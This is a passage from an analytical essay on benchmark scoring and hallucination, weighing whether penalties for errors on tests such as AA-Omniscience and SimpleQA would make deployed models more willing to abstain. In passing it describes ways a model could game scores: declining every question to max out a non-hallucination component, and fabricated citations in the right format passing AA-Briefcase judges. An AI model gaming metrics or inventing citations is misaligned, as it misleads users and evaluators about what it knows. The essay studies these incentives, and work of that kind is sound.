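How often a model says "I don't know" also depends on how it is run. Kalai and colleagues queried the models through an API, which may leave out the system prompt that a developer adds in its own chat application. One line in that prompt could make the same model more or less cautious with the public than it was in the experiment. A chatbot with search also has less reason to decline a question about a birthday, because it can look up the answer. AA-Omniscience allows no tools, so it measures how a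 model handles gaps in its memory, which the model may rarely need to do in daily use.

Effort settings also affect the results, as the Claude figures on AA-Omniscience show. Claude Opus 5.5 has an accuracy of 66% at its "xhigh" setting, the third highest. At "max" it isn't among the top three on accuracy, but its net score is higher than at "xhigh". If Artificial Analysis ranks every setting of every model, as its accuracy list suggests, the model was wrong on at least 20% of the questions at "xhigh" and on at most about 18% at "max", without being right more often. The longer reasoning seems to have turned a few wrong answers into abstentions or partial answers. The difference is small and rounding could account for some of it, but training can't be the cause, because both settings use the same model.

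Abstention rates changed quickly between 2025 and 2026, which is the best sign that developers control how often their models abstain. Google's models went from almost never declining a SimpleQA question to leaving more than a third of AA-Omniscience questions without a full answer, and these later models also rank near the top for knowledge. A change in the training reward, a filter on finished answers, or a separate model that judges them could have caused this. Telling these apart would require two copies of the same system that differ only in the reward, which Gao and colleagues had for their small models.

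## Whether changed benchmarks would change deployed models

OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate* that one good hallucination test has little effect against hundreds of tests that reward guessing, so all the main scores need reworking. For the reworked scores to change deployed models, developers would have to use them to choose and tune models. They would also have to release a more cautious model even when it gets fewer answers right, and a model that is cautious in tests would have to be cautious in conversation too.

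### How many tests would have to change

The reform may not require changing every score. The consistency check, which withholds an answer when a model's two attempts disagree, lowered the accuracy of all four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested but raised their scores at L = 1. Suppose a leaderboard averages plain accuracy tests with tests that deduct a point per error. If the check lowers scores by d points on the accuracy tests and raises them by g points on the others, it raises the average once the share of tests with a penalty exceeds d/(d + g). The table applies this formula to the published SimpleQA scores, in points per 100 questions, with no scoring rule stated.

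| Model | Accuracy lost (d) | Gain at L = 1 (g) | Share of tests that must penalize errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 | 23 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 19 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 9 | 53% |

If one test in ten penalized errors, the check would still lower every model's average, so OpenAI is right that a few extra tests aren't enough. But if half the tests on a leaderboard penalized errors, the check would raise the average for three of the four models. This estimate assumes that the check affects scores on other tests as it does on SimpleQA, but it might reduce accuracy by more or less in mathematics or programming.

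### Whether developers follow the scores

Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* says that competitive pressure to show constant progress leads companies to optimize models for leaderboards. It cites a study of Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Major companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, privately tested many variants there and released only the best scores. Even if ten variants were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 15 points above the average.

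Reiter (2025), who quotes the study by Singh and colleagues at length, found it discouraging because Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench were the leaderboards he respected most. The study is good evidence that companies care about their rank, but weaker evidence about what they deploy, because a company can enter one variant on a leaderboard and sell another. It also suggests that a company could pick variants to suit a reformed leaderboard without making its product more cautious.

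Developers have sometimes accepted lower accuracy for fewer errors, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, by contrast, had a 50% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 14 points higher than an earlier Opus model's, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 newsletter article. Opus 5 still ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with 61 points to Claude Fable 5's 60, because it did so well on office work. An index can therefore include a penalty for errors without that penalty determining which model ranks first.

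When a test states its scoring rule, a model can follow the rule there and still guess confidently in conversation, so caution on these tests is the least certain to carry over to users. Developers would need another reason to make their models cautious by default.

### Users who prefer an answer

A company might keep a model that guesses because its customers like it. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions and gets three refusals may switch to a competitor that answers all ten, and may not notice that two of those answers are false. If voters on Chatbot Arena, like some annotators, prefer confident answers to hedged ones, that leaderboard also rewards bluffing, and putting a scoring rule in the prompt wouldn't change how people vote.

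This strong objection probably overstates how often a cautious model would refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of SimpleQA's questions, but annotators had selected those for difficulty. If a model were unsure about only one everyday question in twenty, it could decline that one and answer the other nineteen as before. A chatbot can also avoid bluffing without refusing, by giving its best guess and labeling it as one. OpenAI's post cites the company's own rules, under which it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

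Neither side has much direct evidence on how users respond. Raters and voters judge an answer when they read it, usually before they find out whether it was true, so their preferences don't show what they would want after acting on a false answer. Kalai and colleagues' experiments measure test scores, not users' reactions. A developer could get much of the missing evidence by giving a random group of users a more cautious version of the same model, then tracking how many keep using it and how many rely on false answers.

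### The cost of estimating confidence

Wei Xing objected in The Conversation in 2025 that measuring uncertainty takes extra computation. A company that answers enormous numbers of questions would have to pay for it on each one. The consistency check can add a lot of computation, since it requires two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary chatbot produces one answer.

OpenAI replies that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. It gives the example of a question in Māori, where a small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be in its answer. This answers the claim that only large models can recognize their limits, but it doesn't address the complaint about running costs. The example is also an easy case, because the model doesn't know the language at all. It is harder for a model to recognize that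 it lacks a particular fact about a name it knows.

Running costs depend on the method. A model trained to state its confidence adds only a few words to each response, and abandoning hopeless attempts early, as Davidov and colleagues proposed, saves computation. A company could also reserve the consistency check for answers with low stated confidence. If one answer in five were checked, and the second answer and the comparison each cost as much as the first answer, the average cost would rise by 40%, compared with 200% if every answer were checked. But the filter would miss confident errors, and current models report 90–100% confidence far too often. The cost objection therefore applies mainly to companies whose models can't yet assess their own answers cheaply.

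### Changing the reward instead

Developers control their own training and can reward abstention without anyone's permission. Wei, Yang and colleagues halved a model's errors by changing one number in its reward. Google's models went from almost never abstaining to abstaining often within a year, while most tests still gave no credit for it. On this view, reforming public benchmarks is a slow way to bring about a change that companies could make themselves.

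A company acting alone faces a disadvantage that it wouldn't face if every company changed. Without the consistency check, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were level on SimpleQA at 49% accuracy. If OpenAI alone had adopted the check, GPT-5 would have fallen to 42% and trailed by 7 points. If the leaderboard had used the score at L = 1, the same decision would have put GPT-5 26 points ahead. A change in scoring alters the reward for every company at once, and OpenAI writes in its post that such a change could broaden the use of existing techniques.

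The effect of changing benchmarks would depend on how much a company values its rank. Some companies have reduced errors under the old scoring, so models can improve without benchmark reform. Reform would help most with companies that compete mainly on accuracy scores.

### One penalty for every use

Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty L suits both a quiz game and a hospital. They say the 50% threshold implied by L = 1 isn't appropriate everywhere but is arguably better than the present threshold of 0%. Keeping plain accuracy is also a choice of L, since it sets the penalty at zero, which suits only uses where a wrong guess does no harm.

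Their examples also show a problem that adjusting L can't fix. Overstating the weight limit on a lift's sign is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. Even for the same lift, if the true limit is 630 kg, an answer of 800 kg could get someone hurt, while an answer of 500 kg only causes inconvenience. A grader that marks both wrong deducts the same L points for each. Testing a model at several stated penalties would show whether it adapts to them, but judging which mistakes are dangerous requires scoring rules written for a particular field.

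### What Artificial Analysis scores now

AA-Omniscience did not exist when the preprint came out in September 2025. By November 2026, it made up 15% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The weights in the index's methodology show the extent of this change. The table groups the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the index by how they treat a failed attempt.

| Share of index | Tests | Scoring |
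|---|---|---|
| 50% | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt, HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf | All or nothing; a wrong answer and no answer both score 0 |
| 20% | FrontierCode 2.0, AutomationBench-AA | Partial marks, but 0 for a serious failure |
| 15% | AA-Briefcase | Checks on each submission, plus comparisons between submissions |
| 10% | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly |
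| 5% | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | One minus the hallucination rate |

Only the last row gives a model credit for declining. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey. Models are still prompted for a confidence score, but Artificial Analysis counts only whether the answer is right. In AutomationBench-AA, an office agent that breaks a safeguard gets 0, the same as one that does nothing, so an agent loses no points by trying.

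Still, the 5% weight matters more than its size suggests, because hallucination rates can change a great deal. The consistency check cuts GPT-5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA from 86% to 24%, which would add 3.1 index points, while the lost accuracy would subtract 0.7. The net gain of 2.4 points would disappear if the check also lowered scores on the all-or-nothing tests by more than about 5 points. A developer could avoid that loss by making the model more cautious only on factual questions. By contrast, the 14-point rise in Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate would subtract only 0.7 points at these weights.

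The non-hallucination component can also reward a model for declining to answer. A model that declined every question would earn the full 5 points, while one that answered everything and got 40% right would earn 4. Developers have little reason to exploit this, since other skills make up most of the index. But it shows why Artificial Analysis needs to keep accuracy alongside the rate.

AA-Briefcase, which has the same weight as the whole of AA-Omniscience, may reward made-up citations. Its agents work through business projects with thousands of files and have no internet access. They can abandon an impossible task but are told not to abandon one just because it is difficult. The judges see the submitted files but not any outside sources they cite, and are told to assess whether a citation is "present, specific, and well-formed". A made-up citation in the right form could therefore pass, as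 o1-preview's invented recipe links might have.

Two tests outside the index come closer to what the reformers want. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, each task's score is the share of three judges who find that the work meets every requirement, and any material hallucination reduces it to zero. A model that adds a doubtful case to an otherwise complete brief risks the whole score, so it does better to leave the case out unless the task requires it. That incentive applies to long answers, which a right-or-wrong test of single facts doesn't cover.

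AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis test, gives a model credit for a task only if it solves the task in all five attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt gets credit about 0.2% of the time, while one with a 90% chance gets credit 59% of the time. Abstaining still earns nothing, so guessing is still better, but a guess that is unlikely to be right adds almost nothing to the expected score.

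Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions, where a heavier penalty for errors would make sense. Yet avoiding hallucinated figures and citations counts for 5% of its finance index, according to *能力指数の方法論*, the Japanese version of its methodology.

Benchmark designers are moving towards tests of practical work. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 added tasks that people get paid to do, and quotes a researcher as saying that the index now measures intelligence "less by recall and more by economically useful action". When a model can complete only part of a spreadsheet, the equivalent of answering "I don't know" to a question about a date of birth is to deliver the part that works and flag the rest. Most of these tests give no specific credit for doing that.

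### What developers publish

The major developers report hallucination differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives separate rates for correct answers, errors and abstentions on SimpleQA, so a reader can apply any penalty for errors. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the net score, and Google's announcement of Gemini 3 used plain accuracy as its headline figure. A net score alone doesn't show how often a model errs or abstains, since a score of 7 could mean 37 right answers and 30 wrong ones, or 7 right answers and 93 abstentions.

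*Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds this kind of inconsistency across leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs, so readers can't reliably compare results or tell what a report has left out. The headline index loses further detail when others reuse it. Raschka (2026) added the index's scores to a public gallery of language models, showing each model's total and four category scores. In his snapshot from 2 November, Mistral Large 4 scores 31.7 in the "General" category, which combines AA-Omniscience's accuracy and non-hallucination scores with HLE-Diamond. A developer could raise that score by teaching the model more facts or by making it guess less, and a reader of the gallery couldn't tell which.
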